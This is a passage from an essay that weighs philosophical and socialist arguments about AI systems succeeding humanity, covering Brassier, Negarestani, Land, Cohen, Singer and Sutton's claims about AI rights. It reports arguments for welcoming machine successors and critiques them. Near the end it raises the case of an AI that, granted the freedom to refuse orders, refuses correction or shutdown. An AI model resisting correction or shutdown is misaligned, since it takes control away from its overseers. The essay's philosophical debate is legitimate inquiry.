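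Both manifestos reject the argument that something is good because it is natural. This rules out one bad argument against Sutton, that machines are unnatural, but neither manifesto supplies an argument for machine successors. The xenofeminists want people to have more control over their own bodies, including their hormones and reproduction, and an AI that displaced those people would take that control away.

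### Reason's power to revise the human

The philosopher Ray Brassier comes closer to Sutton. In "Prometheanism and Its Critics" (2014), he argues that there is no fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and the world. Critics such as Jean-Pierre Dupuy fear that new technologies will upset a balance between what people make and what they are given, such as birth and death. Brassier answers that nobody has shown why the given deserves respect. He finds support in Marx, and Gordon quotes his remark that "a genus-being must harbour a transcendent potential", where "genus-being" is another translation of species-being. Brassier is right that a limit is not sacred just because it is old, but it is much easier to show that people may change themselves than that something else may replace them.

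Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, tries to derive an obligation to change from humanism itself. The argument begins in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014):

1. Being human, in the sense that matters, means taking part in giving and asking for reasons. He calls this sapience, as distinct from sentience, the capacity to sense and respond.
2. Anyone committed to humanity must work out what the commitment implies and accept the consequences.
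3. Reasoning can revise any belief, including the picture people have of themselves.
4. A commitment to humanity is therefore a commitment to revising and rebuilding what it means to be human.

Negarestani calls the result inhumanism, and distinguishes it from both antihumanism and a "conservative humanism" based on preserving a fixed image of man. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), he adds that the agents who do this work need not be biological, and links AGI to the automation of reasoning. He says that after enough revision, it might not be useful to call what remains human. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) argues that his programme could eventually permit inorganic forms of life.

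Negarestani's argument would permit only successors that could recognise norms, answer objections and change their minds for good reasons. A system that had merely learned to collect rewards would not qualify, even if it had beaten every rival. Nor could a company claim his support for replacing people without convincing them, because it would have stopped giving them reasons. The fourth step is the weak point if it is meant to lead to succession. People still exist after they revise their picture of themselves, and the argument does not show that reason requires removing anyone who can reason.

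The stress on sapience also has troubling implications for people who cannot reason. Negarestani writes that without the capacity to reason together, "human is only a biological fact". Babies and people with severe dementia cannot give reasons, but they can suffer, and a theory that tied all value to reasoning would have trouble explaining why their suffering matters. He is defining a commitment in these essays, not saying who may be killed, but anyone who uses them to judge successors has to face this problem. In *The Inhuman*, a short summary of the argument, Negarestani (2022) says he now has critical objections to it himself.

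He also scorns what he calls "kitsch Marxism", in which people respond to every proposal with a stock question such as "who decides?" That is a very good question when a handful of companies propose to build humanity's successor, though it can be a lazy reply.

### Nick Land and whatever wins

Negarestani and Nick Land both write about "the inhuman", but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Land wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* explains that he regards capitalism as already a kind of AI, with markets, corporate plans and engineering as its thoughts. He argues that modern society reverses means and ends, so that tools people made for some purpose become the purpose. When the magazine's writer told Land that the system should keep serving people, Land politely called this the view of a "monkey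 socialist".

Marx would have recognised much of the description, since he defined capital as money that exists to make more money. He thought people could undo this reversal of means and ends. Land thinks they can't, and sides with the machines. In Land's view, intelligence grows only through struggle, in war, markets and evolution, and decays wherever means reliably serve ends.

Palladium considers the accelerationist arguments too strong to dismiss easily, but the strong ones are predictions. If competition is driving people out, a socialist has an urgent reason to stop it. To conclude that people should welcome the outcome, Land also needs the claim that whatever wins deserves to win. A virus that killed everyone would win too, and nobody would call that an improvement. Greater intelligence wouldn't make the winner deserving either, because an AI could be extremely good at achieving worthless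 goals.

### If history made us, why stop now?

Humanists also have trouble justifying the wish to keep humanity in its twenty-first-century form. Marx wrote in 1847 that all history is "nothing but a continuous transformation of human nature". If so, that wish looks as arbitrary as wanting to keep the guilds.

One answer comes from Norman Geras, who argued in *Marx and Human Nature* (1983) that Marx always believed in some lasting human needs, such as food, company and varied activity, and judged societies by whether they met them. These needs explain why people in any period have something to lose, but they don't show that beings with other needs would be worse.

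A better answer depends on who makes the change. When Marx wrote about human nature being transformed, he meant people changing through their own activity. Workers change themselves in this sense when they cut their hours and take up music, but not when their employer replaces them with robots. A humanist can accept very large changes that people make to themselves, perhaps even Bernal's cylinders if people freely chose them, and still reject a separate successor built by a company. The distinction is less clear when change takes many generations, because nobody can consent on behalf of their great-grandchildren, but that is a reason to go slowly.

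G. A. Cohen gave a third answer late in life, in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. For example, someone who loves a friend doesn't replace her with a wittier one. Cohen did not extend this to injustice, which he still wanted to abolish, so his argument supports preserving people but not capitalism. It is the most direct reply to Sutton because it would hold even if the machines were superior. It won't persuade anyone who thinks only the total amount of good in the universe matters.

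### Equality with machines

If some AI systems did have interests, socialists who believe in equality could hardly ignore them. Under the philosopher Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, similar interests count equally, whoever has them, so pain in a machine would be as bad as the same pain in a person. Equal consideration doesn't require identical treatment, since a machine may have no use for food or a pension but might have an interest in not being deleted.

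Copying makes equality much harder. If every copy of a program had a vote, a company could win an election among 50 million people by running 51 million copies. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who had worked with Armstrong on the model of the AI race, pointed out another problem in 2021. Engineers might build minds that get far more happiness than people do from the same resources, and a society that maximised happiness would have to give these minds nearly everything. The old socialist principle of giving to each according to their needs doesn't avoid this, because it assumes that nobody designs those needs, and a company could decide how much its machines needed.

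Socialists have rarely argued for solidarity with machines. The Soviet artist Alexander Rodchenko wrote from Paris in 1925 that things should be people's comrades instead of their slaves, but he meant well-designed objects. Karel Čapek was not a Marxist, but in his play *R.U.R.* (1920) a visitor from the League of Humanity wants to free the robots, artificial workers who later kill nearly all humans. Atle Mikkola Kjøsen's idea of an android proletarian is closer to an argument for solidarity, but he was asking whether such a worker could produce surplus value, not what human workers would owe it.

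Sutton has gone further than most socialists here. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI to the politics of people and recommends decentralised cooperation over central control based on fear. A socialist could agree with him about slavery. But a worker's most basic freedom is to refuse an order, and an AI with that freedom could also refuse to be corrected or shut down. Until people know how to build machines they can trust with that freedom, they would have to choose between owning beings with interests and losing control of them.

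They can avoid the choice by not building such machines. Abolitionists freed people who already existed, and had no duty to bring more slaves into the world in order to free them. If AGI might have interests, a socialist has a further reason to stop companies from making it, because the companies would be manufacturing a class of workers they owned outright.
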